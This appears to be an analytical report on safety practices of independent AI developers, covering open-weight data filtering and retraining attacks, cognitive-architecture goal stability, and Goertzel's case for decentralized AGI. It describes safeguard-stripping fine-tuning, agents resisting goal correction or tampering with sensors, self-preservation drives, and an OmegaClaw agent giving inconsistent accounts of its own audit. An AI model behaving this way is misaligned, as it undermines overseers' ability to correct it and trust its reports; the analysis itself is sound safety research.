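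The missing safety documents matter more for a group's next model than for its current one. A group that has never tested for dangerous capabilities has no earlier result to compare with and nobody responsible for noticing a change. It will also have published the weights before anyone else can examine the model.

### Who signed the pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that signed promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

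The first 16 signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. None of the seven developers in the table signed, but they did not necessarily refuse. The governments were recruiting companies that might build the most capable models, and in 2024 few people would have counted a Bittensor subnet among them.

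Magic, a San Francisco start-up that says it wants to build AGI, comes closest to an independent project. It had about two dozen staff when it signed, but it also had several hundred million dollars from investors, which sets it apart from nearly every project in the surveys. Magic published a short policy that requires it to begin full testing for dangerous capabilities if its model reaches a given score on a public programming test. A small company can write such a rule in a few pages, and following it takes almost no work until the model is capable enough to approach that score.

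Meta and Zhipu both signed the Seoul pledge, and both supplied base models to independent developers in the table. The pledge covers a signer's own decision to release a model, so it doesn't bind Nous Research or Prime Intellect when they use the released weights.

The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. An independent developer could accept such loose terms without much expense. The shared alerts would help it, since a small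 team is unlikely to discover on its own that criminals are using its model.

### The case for models that refuse less

Nous Research is the only developer in the table that treats refusals mainly as a fault. It describes its Hermes models as neutrally aligned, meaning they should follow the instructions and values the user supplies instead of imposing the company's. On this view, refusals hinder novelists, security researchers and anyone with an awkward but legitimate question, and let a few companies decide what everybody may ask.

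For Hermes 4, Nous wrote 166 requests in 32 categories that other chatbots commonly decline, and gave models points for answering them. In three categories, it gave points for refusing instead: harm to children, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. The largest Hermes 4 scored about 57%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored around 17%.

Academic researchers have made a broader version of the argument. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a censor could suppress information using each of the methods developers use to control models, from filtering training data to blocking answers at run time. A government that filtered public data could even shape models without their developers' knowledge.

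Nous also has a practical point in its favour, which is that one more model without refusals adds little to what a determined person can do if that person can already download one. EleutherAI, which takes safety research seriously, agrees with much of this. In a post about its *Deep Ignorance* work, it calls refusal training and input filters fragile and doubts that either can protect a model that people download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to remove safeguards.

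The reply is that many people who might do harm aren't determined to do it. Refusals still stop someone who asks on impulse and wouldn't go looking for a modified model, and they may protect a user in distress. Nous accepts this reasoning for some harms by making three exceptions, so the disagreement is about which requests a model should refuse. A company can reasonably refuse fewer than Anthropic does. It is harder to defend doing so without testing the model's knowledge, because when a model answers nearly everything, its safety depends more on not having dangerous knowledge.

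EleutherAI concluded from the same doubts that a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. For all but one model, they first removed documents connected with biological weapons.

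The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing two or more technical terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the flagged documents and released those it classed as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents.

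O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this set, compared with 25% for pure guessing. They therefore dropped the items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

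The team then attacked its own models, as someone who had downloaded them might. It retrained them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models had gained some of this knowledge but still had much less of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It wore off even when the team retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

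The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent, so computing is not a real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues see the data as a bigger one, because the question set and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody knows how much expertise an attacker would need for this.

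Filtering failed most clearly when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, which filtered models could then answer questions about well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the papers. Training the models on false biology also failed as a defence and sometimes raised their scores. Filtering doesn't seem to work against toxicity either. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and got models that were at times easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because toxicity, unlike virology, doesn't depend on a few specialized documents.

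This was still impressive work for a small group. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering by then, but none had said exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. EleutherAI released the models and the filtering code but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

Other independent projects could use the work directly. Covenant AI started its large training run in September 2025, a month after the paper appeared, and trained mostly on DCLM, the public collection of web text that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with the size of the model. Covenant's model was more than ten times as large, so the classifier's share of the computing would have fallen from 0.83% to about 0.08%. Quentin Anthony co-wrote both the filtering paper and Lidin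 and colleagues' paper on the Covenant run, so someone on the project knew the method. Lidin and colleagues don't mention filtering for safety or give a reason for not doing it.

### Second thoughts about filtering

A year later, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open weights and worried that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture". In 2025 the team had argued that a model that needed a search tool to find dangerous facts gave its user little help, because the user could search for them directly. By autumn 2026 O'Brien was running AI agents around the clock and found them a great help with programming, despite already knowing how to program. Agents could similarly help an attacker who already had the right papers. A commenter asked which companies were relying on filtering, and the discussion turned to Moonshot,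 which had announced that it had filtered data to limit a new Kimi model's hacking skills.

Later experiments quantified the same doubt. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to a billion parameters. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before a filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel.

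This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models had not caught up after 3,000 times as much text. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get much better at predicting the next word of a medical paper by learning the style and vocabulary, but it needs to know the fact to answer an exam question. The models and subjects differed too. A developer who claims that a model resists a certain number of tokens of retraining needs to say what the attacker was trying to recover.

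Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to improve on filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one reversed step, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At the smallest model size tested, an attacker then needed three times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, and at a billion parameters the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. That model lost little general ability, although it did somewhat worse on biology. However, 2.09 million tokens is still only 20 novels' worth of text, and Glarou and Jaggi did not try the method on Apertus, a model many times larger that their university helped to make.

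Other research is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI tried a form of filtering on its gpt-oss models and found it ineffective. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which includes experiments on EleutherAI's models, argues that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the information will be hard to restore.

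### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien and several others who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open weights safer. *Deep Ignorance* bears on the first six. Three concern training data: which harms filtering can prevent, whether it works across languages and model sizes, and whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. The next three concern training methods. For two of these, the study's results were mainly failures: training on false biology worked poorly, and the models could still use whatever papers they were given.

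Four more problems concern testing. They include the lack of a standard way to attack an open model before release, uncertainty about which attacks are the worst, and the inability to test the thousands of modified versions that people upload. A small developer who wanted to test a model properly would have to design much of the test alone, which is a better justification for the gaps in the table than lack of money.

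The other six concern release and tracking. Three of them are about whether a developer could release a model in stages, for instance by keeping some of its layers on a private server at first. Outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant traffic between the two parts makes the model slow. Pluralis Research, which plans to split a model among its contributors, would face similar difficulties permanently.

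The last three are about marking models so that others can recognize them, tracing which model descends from which, and proving how a developer trained one. Proof of training would be especially valuable on a network like Bittensor. EleutherAI could filter its data because one team chose all of it, but each participant in the Teutonic competition chose their own, so the organizers could only have asked people to leave certain documents out. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a participant had complied without revealing the rest of the data. Casper and colleagues write that this still takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

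An easier option for the organizers is to add a safety check to the scoring, the one rule that every participant has to follow. They already compare each new version with the current best on the same passages of text. They could add questions about dangerous biology and reject any version that scored too high. Participants would have an incentive to hide their models' abilities, so the test would need to include some retraining to reveal them.

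## Safety claims for cognitive architectures

Developers of open models try to control what information a finished network contains and which requests it will answer. Builders of cognitive architectures hope to get safety from the design itself. They claim that people can inspect a system that reasons in explicit symbols, that designers can give it goals that persist when it rewrites its own code, and that teachers can raise it to have good values, much as parents raise a child.

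Hyperon's developers say the most about all three. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built around one large shared memory, the Atomspace, a network whose nodes and links stand for concepts, facts, goals and procedures. Several processes work on this memory at once. One draws uncertain conclusions, another evolves small programs, and a third distributes importance scores among the items to decide which get attention. Programs in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, are stored in the same network, so the system can examine and change them like any other knowledge. The team admitted in 2023 that early versions lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old, so most of the team's safety claims concern a system that nobody has built yet.

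### One inference in full

Hyperon's main reasoning method is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Each statement in PLN has a strength, the estimated probability that it is true, and a confidence, which indicates how far to trust that estimate.

Suppose a household robot has to decide whether to keep a child away from the powders in the garage. Nobody has told it whether they are poisonous. It does know that 80% of the garage powders are cleaning products and that 90% of cleaning products are poisonous. It also knows that, of all the things in the house, 10% are cleaning products and 20% are poisonous. Call the garage powders A, cleaning products B and poisonous things C. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard deduction rule, in which s stands for strength:

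s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

The first part covers the powders that are cleaning products and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the other 20%, for which the robot falls back on the overall rate of poison among things that aren't cleaning products. Poisonous cleaning products make up 9% of the things in the house, and other poisonous things make up 11%. Since 90% of the things in the house aren't cleaning products, about 12% of those are poisonous, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.024. Adding the two parts, the robot concludes that about 74% of the powders are poisonous and keeps the child out.

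Anyone who doubts the answer can see what to change. If only half of the powders are cleaning products, the figure drops to 51%. An inspector can also find and question the rule's assumption that a cleaning product in the garage is as likely to be poisonous as one anywhere else. The family may keep only harmless powders there. If garage powders make up 1% of the things in the house, the robot's figures are compatible with any share of them being poisonous, from zero to 100%.

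Goertzel calls the independence assumption crude and offers another rule, which treats concepts as round regions in a space of features. This rule gives 72% here. The gap can be wider: if the two main premises were 30% each, the standard rule would give 22% and the alternative 15%. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule the designers chose as well as which facts the system used. Even so, the auditor can inspect far more than with a neural network that outputs "74%" and no list of premises. The claim that people can inspect the reasoning is correct for a single step.

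### From one step to a million

Reading a million inferences at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. An auditor could instead trace back from one worrying action. If every conclusion rests on two others, a chain ten layers deep contains at most 1,023 inferences, which would take about three hours to read. A chain twenty layers deep could contain more than a million.

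Tracing backwards also finds only the inferences the system made. Goertzel and colleagues write that the biggest challenge for PLN, and for every other logical reasoner, has always been inference control, the choice of which steps to take. They plan for Hyperon to search its own records for sequences of steps that worked and favour similar ones. The household robot might then learn that checking for children rarely changes how a cleaning job turns out, and stop checking. If a child got hurt as a result, the log could contain no false statements. The fault would lie in a learned habit of attention, and an auditor would have to study many past episodes statistically to find it, much as researchers study neural networks. Hyperon is also supposed to invent its own concepts, which people may have no words for.

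SingularityNET built the OmegaClaw agents on Hyperon and added a neural network. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* describes a control loop of about 200 lines of MeTTa that anyone can read and modify. But a language model directs the two reasoning engines, one using PLN and the other the logic of NARS. In *OmegaClaw Core*, SingularityNET labels the software experimental and supplies it "AS IS".

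In the garage example, the language model would pick the question, turn the family's remarks into "80%" and "90%", and decide how to use the answer. The deduction itself would remain readable, but mistakes and manipulation are more likely to enter before or after it. Goertzel and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They suggested that Hyperon could consult a language model about ordinary human ethics and use PLN to check that nobody had tricked it. PLN can check that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but those premises would most likely come from the language model.

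There is one informal test on a running system, which Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. Patrick Hammer, the main developer of OmegaClaw, asked an agent to audit its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven. A colleague then challenged them and found that some were inflated. The agent gave inconsistent counts of how many the colleague had caught, five in one message and two in a later one, but in both accounts its own audit had caught none.

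With help from several language models, Goertzel turned the episode into a theorem. Let θ be the share of hidden inconsistencies that forced, scheduled audits find, λ the penalty for dishonesty, and B a constant for the cost of honest repair. The theorem bounds the agent's total dishonesty only if λ × θ is greater than B. If the audits find nothing, no penalty is large enough. Otherwise, the required penalty depends on which of the two counts is right. If the audits find two-sevenths of the inconsistencies, λ must exceed 3.5 times B, and if they find five-sevenths, it must exceed 1.4 times B.

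According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself accordingly. But the agent wrote that the new audits were "validated but dormant" and not part of its continuous loop. Its messages are also the only evidence in the post that the audits work, and its reports about itself had just failed a check. This is one anecdote from the system's maker, but it supports the modest conclusion that an explicit memory helps an outsider who looks for errors and does not make the agent a reliable judge of itself.

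### Goals that survive a rewrite

Programmers can supply Hyperon's top-level goals, or the system can form them itself from its concepts and attention values. Goertzel and colleagues think a mixture is probably best. The system then derives smaller goals from these by reasoning. For later versions that rewrite their own code, the researchers propose GOLEM, in which one program acts in the world while a second searches for better designs for the first, tests each candidate before installing it, and can return to the old version if things go badly. The top-level goals could stay fixed or change much more slowly than the rest. The researchers say that how goals would develop in such a system is "not at all well understood".

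In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes protecting an AGI's goals with a metagoal, a goal about how the other goals may change. Designers would build it in throughout the system. One kind of metagoal aims to keep the top goals constant, and another lets them drift slowly. For systems at or above the human level, Goertzel rejects unchangeable goal code, built-in guardrails and AI guardians. He argues that the flexible parts of a system would find ways around the fixed ones, that an AGI could persuade or bribe somebody to change what it couldn't change itself, and that a guardian AI's reliability would depend on its own motives.

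The first kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule always brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, repeating it leads every starting point to the same final point, where change stops. Suppose each round of rewriting halves the share of its effort that a system devotes to human welfare, then adds 0.1. A system that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.55, then 0.375, then 0.29, and settles at 0.2. A system that starts at 0.1 also settles at 0.2. Both end up with stable goals, but the designers who started at 0.9 have lost most of what they wanted, because the rewriting rule alone determines the end point. Goertzel's version deals with probabilities over the system's whole state, but there too the theorem guarantees only that the system settles, not that the result is good.

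Goertzel acknowledges that the proofs are sketches, that the conditions may be hard to meet, and that it would be "foolish to think we could control or strongly constrain" such systems. The paper gives too little attention to the risk in one of its suggestions. In a hybrid version, a system that found no way to survive or grow under either kind of metagoal could set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. A shutdown order would put the system in that situation, so the protection could lapse when the operators needed it most.

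*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) brings these ideas closer to present-day software. It describes a chat agent whose needs, such as competence, affiliation and staying within legitimate bounds, are stored as numbers that people can look up. The design relies on an earlier framework called MetaMo, which has a looser contraction condition, and blends each new motivational state with the old one so that sudden changes are rare. The agent scores each possible action against every goal and takes the one with the highest total. Objections lower an action's score, and Mikeda and Goertzel write that strong objections, especially about safety, have "veto-like force".

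As written, the formula doesn't provide that veto, because it applies each objection within one goal and then adds the goals' scores together. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted goals, competence and legitimacy. A forbidden action scores 0.9 on competence and, after a total objection, zero on legitimacy, for an average of 0.45. A harmless action scores 0.4 on both and averages 0.4, so the agent chooses the forbidden one. The designers could fix this by applying safety objections to every goal. An advantage of explicit designs is that a reader can find such a problem by hand before anyone runs the system.

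The project's page *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to public code for MetaMo, but Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. They have not yet connected the scoring rule to the stability guarantee. They also say a system could learn to "simulate compliance while optimizing some latent objective", and they propose keeping logs at several levels to address this.

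A serious trial of goal stability would need agents that modify themselves and a way to measure what happens to their goals. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), written after a 2026 conference, Goertzel plans something like this with groups of OmegaClaw agents. The agents would add one mechanism at a time, compare the new version with its parent under matched conditions, and keep, shelve or reject it. The tests would check whether permission limits and the ability to undo changes had survived, and a simple fixed program would decide what is permitted. That program looks like the kind of guardrail Goertzel dismissed in 2024, although that objection was to using one on far more capable systems. The test suite doesn't exist yet, and Goertzel writes that the hoped-for cycle of improvement "remains to be demonstrated".

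### What the theory of AIXI adds

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, but it is useful for safety because researchers can prove what an extremely capable agent would do. Goertzel and colleagues say that Hyperon contains no implementation of AIXI, though the theory influenced its development.

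Such an agent might tamper with its reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving agents a device that lets them rewrite their own observations. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the device to give itself perfect scores, while a knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it learns nothing from data it has made up.

In 2016, Hutter and three colleagues, led by Tom Everitt, studied agents that can modify themselves. Suppose an agent values diamonds and expects to mine 100 of them, but could rewrite its goal so that doing nothing earns 1,000 points. If it judges the future by the goal it will have then, it makes the switch because 1,000 is more than 100. If it judges by its present goal, it keeps that goal because switching would mean no diamonds. A third kind of agent doesn't foresee that a new goal will change its behaviour, so it may switch by accident. Only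 the second kind is safe from corrupting itself, and only if it understands the consequences of a rewrite.

By the same reasoning, an agent has as much reason to protect a mistaken goal as a good one. If the programmers realize that they should have asked for food and try to correct the goal, the agent has a reason to resist, because by its present standard it would lose 100 diamonds. In later work, Everitt, Hutter and others described agents that plan as if their goal will never change and so gain nothing by blocking a correction. They also pointed out that an agent can leave its goal unchanged and tamper with what its sensors detect, for example by covering a camera with a picture of diamonds.

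These results are theorems about idealized agents. The closest experiments used tiny grid worlds that DeepMind researchers built in 2017 to pose problems such as reward tampering and self-modification. Ordinary learning agents, which were neural networks, did not solve these problems satisfactorily. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of goal stability in Hyperon, NARS or AERA.

### Raising a machine well

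Pei Wang, who designed NARS, doubts that a system's initial goals can determine whether it is safe. In Wang's theory, a system short of knowledge and time can't work out everything its original goals imply, so it derives smaller goals from them and soon pursues these for their own sake. For example, a system whose goal is to please its user may learn that quick answers please people, then keep giving them even when they mislead. A system's conduct therefore depends on its experience as well as its design, and Wang concludes that making an AGI safe is largely a matter of educating it. Researchers would learn how to do that by working with real systems, because they can't work it out from theory in advance.

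The way NARS weighs evidence shows how such teaching might work. As Goertzel describes it, each belief has a frequency, the proportion of evidence in its favour, and a confidence of n / (n + k), where n is the amount of evidence and k is a constant. With k set at 1, nine lessons that all support sharing produce a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. If a second teacher then gives nine lessons against sharing, the frequency falls to 0.5, but the confidence rises to 0.95 because the evidence, though evenly split, has doubled. Confidence never reaches 1, so later teaching can always correct a bad lesson or undo a good one. This matters a great deal for open-source software, because anyone who downloads it can teach it.

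In a related 2016 proposal, Kristinn Thórisson, who leads AERA, and two colleagues argued against trying to prove in advance that each self-modification is safe. Instead, a system would grow through many small changes based on experience, and a teacher would test at every stage whether the system had understood the lesson. Goertzel and colleagues on the Hyperon team similarly find it intuitive that early systems will develop compassionate attitudes from working in healthcare or education.

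Parents can raise children partly because children are born with human feelings, including a wish for approval and some distress at other people's pain. A NARS system has no such feelings unless its designers supply a substitute. A teacher also sees mainly behaviour, and cannot tell from it whether a pupil behaves well only when watched. Explicit goals would help, since the teacher could look up how strongly the system had come to favour quick answers. But a teacher would struggle to check the goals of a system that had derived a hundred thousand of them.

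Some of these ideas have been implemented. AERA learned to take part in a simple interview by watching people do it, so an architecture can pick up social behaviour from examples. The Hyperon team found that language models such as GPT-4 were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. Neither experiment tested whether the system would abandon what it had learned when it could gain by doing so, which is the test that matters for values. Goertzel and colleagues say that people's main ethical failing is putting their own interests first, not ignorance of what is right. If so, a machine's knowledge of ethics is weak evidence about what it will do.

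### The view that catastrophe is unlikely

Some architecture researchers think worries about AGI are overdone. The Hyperon contributors have no shared position on ethics, but Goertzel and colleagues list several beliefs that many early contributors hold. One is that there is "no empirical or logical reason" to think a bad outcome from AGI highly likely. They rate the arguments in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, as barely more compelling than Hollywood films. In their view, much of what makes people dangerous, such as anger, jealousy and self-centredness, may be an accident of human evolution that a designed mind could lack. They also think people are unlikely to be the most compassionate beings that physics allows. Goertzel's own hunch is that if self-modifying systems tend towards any particular character, it will be a kind one.

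The standard answer, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave at an AGI conference in 2008, is that an agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal from changing. So the diamond agent doesn't need anger or jealousy to resist its programmers. The fact that compassionate minds are possible is also weak evidence about how often a hurried project will produce one. Someone who agrees that disaster isn't "highly likely" may still want careful tests if the chance is one in twenty.

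Goertzel could reply that Hyperon isn't meant to be a pure maximizer of one goal. In the theory behind Hyperon, goals come and go in a self-organizing system, and Omohundro's argument fits such a system less well. But the same theory says that every open-ended intelligence has a drive to preserve its existence and boundaries. Goertzel calls this drive individuation, and it is the same as self-preservation, the first item on Omohundro's list. The Hyperon team is right that nobody has shown catastrophe to be likely, but its own theory gives a reason to test for self-preservation early.

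### Boards and promises

If the designs can't yet guarantee safety, people outside the project could still review the plans. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the researcher Joshua Fox proposed university review boards for this purpose in 2013, and Fitzgerald and colleagues also recommended them in 2020. Under Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal, the boards would decide whether an AI proposal might lead to AGI. Work that might do so would face supervision, limits on funding, or a partial or complete ban, while research on safety measures would be encouraged.

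The hard part is recognizing the dangerous proposals. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, and a board looking for AGI could easily have passed it as narrow work. A university board wouldn't have seen the paper anyway, because Google researchers wrote most of it. Nor would it see Hyperon, which a foundation and several companies develop.

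The boards that review experiments on people don't fill the gap because, under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. A professor could therefore build an AGI without the board approval that interviewing students about a chatbot can require.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, started in 2020, is a closer equivalent. Researchers seeking money from one of the university's AI grant programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would address them. A panel drawn from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes, and Stanford released the money only after the review was finished. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said that the process had influenced their project's design. This shows that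 academics will tolerate such a board. However, it considers harm to society in general and has no special test for AGI. Its authority also depends on the grant, so it does not cover a professor who builds an architecture with students and no outside money.

The AERA group has made a firmer commitment on military funding. In 2015 the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, which Thórisson directs, adopted an ethics policy that bars it from taking military money or working with organizations that the military funds or controls. It also turns away civilian partners that had military sponsorship for 15% or more of their projects over the previous five years. Soar has relied on military money, so the policy gives up a real source of income. Outsiders can check the policy against the institute's list of partners and funders, which they can't do with a promise to teach a machine compassion.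 The policy doesn't make AERA's goals stable or its reasoning easier to follow, and militaries could still download the code because it is open source.

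## The argument that decentralized AGI would be safer

Ben Goertzel has argued for years that an open network with no owner would be the safest place for AGI to appear. Some critics consider open development unsafe simply because anyone can download open-source AGI code, including people its developers would refuse to work with. Goertzel made his fullest case in 2026 in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a reply to plans that two frontier labs had published for the period when AI helps to build its own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down or pausing. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead, and defences to improve faster than attacks. Goertzel thinks that nobody could enforce a pause and that rivals would catch up with any leader within months.

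The essay sets a low standard for success, requiring only that an AGI never destroy, enslave or torment people. The AGI need not share human values or feel affection for people. Goertzel thinks the system most likely to meet this standard is his own, Hyperon running on ASI:Chain, a blockchain that SingularityNET and its partners are still rolling out.

### Seven conditions

Goertzel doesn't claim that decentralization is safe in itself. Its safety depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

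| Condition | What it asks | Goertzel's answer for his own network |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments can find and watch? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing, whether it has rewritten its own code, and whether someone has copied it? | Yes, they can read its memory and reasoning |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or in a sudden leap? | Nobody knows, but readable steps are safer at any speed |
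| Forkability | Can someone split off a copy and run it alone? | Yes, but the copy loses what made the network clever |
| Lead | Does the whole network keep pulling ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster |
| Attack and defence | Who gains more from an early advantage? | Many watchers help defenders, though not enough where harm is irreversible, as in biology |
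| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for humanity, and are they competent? | A collective with constitutional limits comes closer than a company or a state |

The argument has five steps. First, if AGI can run on ordinary machines, nobody can restrict access to it, so the only choice is between kinds of decentralized AGI. The worst kind is ordinary open weights, because everyone's safety then depends on the least responsible person with a copy. Second, a decentralized AGI network's abilities should therefore exist only while the network is running, so that a thief gains little. Third, the network should improve faster than any copy. Fourth, its members should be able to use that lead to contain attackers. The remaining danger is bad governance of the network itself. The fifth step is that a collective whose members can see and contest decisions will govern better than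 a company or a state.

Goertzel names three weak points. First, a determined defector might need an advantage in only one field. For example, a group could use an AGI a tenth as capable as the network to design a plague, then wait it out in a bunker. Second, a rich adversary, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside the network. Third, the biggest token holders might capture the network's governance, which he calls a "live, unsolved engineering problem".

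The argument needs all five steps, so a reader who accepts only four has no reason to accept the conclusion. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. Goertzel's network could still be the safest option, because the alternatives he compares it with, a pause and a national lead, also rest on doubtful steps.

### Open code with a secret inside

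In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes making an open-source system hard to copy by publishing its code but hiding its learned skill at inference control, the choice of which reasoning step to take next. Goertzel expects lessons from biology, finance and other fields to combine into a general skill that a copy trained in only one field would lack.

The network would protect this skill by secret sharing. Suppose one of the numbers in the controller is 6. The network gives three machines the digits 2, 9 and 5, which add up to 16, and the last digit of that sum is the secret. The digits from any two machines aren't enough to reveal it. A second secret, 3, is split into 4, 1 and 8. To add the two secrets, each machine adds its own two digits and keeps the last digit of the result, which gives 6, 0 and 3. These add up to 9, so the machines have computed 6 + 3 without any of them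 having access to either number.

Computer scientists call this secure multiparty computation. It is slow for anything complicated, so Goertzel would use it only for a small set of important decisions and run ordinary reasoning outside it. A machine that requested help from the controller would receive either a refusal or only the next step, such as where to send a question. Riskier tasks would need approval from more machines, chosen because they specialize in relevant fields such as chemistry, security and ethics.

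His scheme succeeds if the most capable system that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract or rebuild from the network is too weak to cause a catastrophe, while the whole network is far above that threshold. Nobody has measured how capable such a system could be, or how capable a detached system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe threshold probably differs from one kind of attack to another.

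Goertzel lists several ways around the protection. An attacker could control enough machines to run the controller, which is easy if one person can pose as many participants. Someone could also collect enough of the network's answers to train an imitation, or find a single careless debugging log. Before the network has learned much, there is hardly any protection. The scheme also does nothing about authorized users who ask for something terrible.

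Pluralis Research has tested a related idea on working language models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a design in which each participant holds a few consecutive layers of a model and passes its results to the next. In a much simplified version, the first participant multiplies its results by 5 and the second divides by 5, so the output stays the same. Later, both change the 5 to 15. Anyone who copied the first part before this change and the second part after it would be multiplying by 5 and dividing by 15, so their answers would be a third of the right size. The real method scrambles long lists of numbers at random, which an attacker can't reverse by guessing.

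Making 10,000 such changes barely altered the predictions of models with up to about a billion parameters. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched copy by retraining it needed at least 60% as much text as training a model from scratch. That would deter a hobbyist, but a rich rival might still prefer it to starting from scratch.

The method also assumes that no attacker holds every part at once. Long and colleagues note that the odds of theft stay low only while the network keeps few copies of each part, but networks grow by adding copies. If 10,000 machines share a model split into eight parts, each part is on 1,250 machines. Someone who joins with 100 machines under false names would have only 1% of the network, but with random assignment they would hold about 12 copies of every part and have no missing parts to repair. To prevent this, the network would have to identify who owns each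 machine, which a permissionless network by definition does not do.

A project can publish its code and still be hard to copy, but only by keeping its most valuable part secret. That weakens Goertzel's claim about observability. In a reasoning system like Hyperon, he would hide the inference control, which could contain a dangerous pattern even if every statement in the log were true. He plans an audit layer that can prove selected facts about the hidden part. An auditor could use it to confirm that the system had followed a known rule, but not to search for problems nobody had anticipated. The more thoroughly the scheme prevents copying, the less outsiders can read, yet the essay gives the network full credit for being both hard to copy and observable.

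### Staying ahead of a copy

Some of a network's advantages can't be downloaded. Anyone may copy Wikipedia, for example, but hardly anyone reads the copies, because the editors and readers stayed with the original. Goertzel expects that a network with fresh data, many users and many cooperating agents would likewise keep its advantage over copies.

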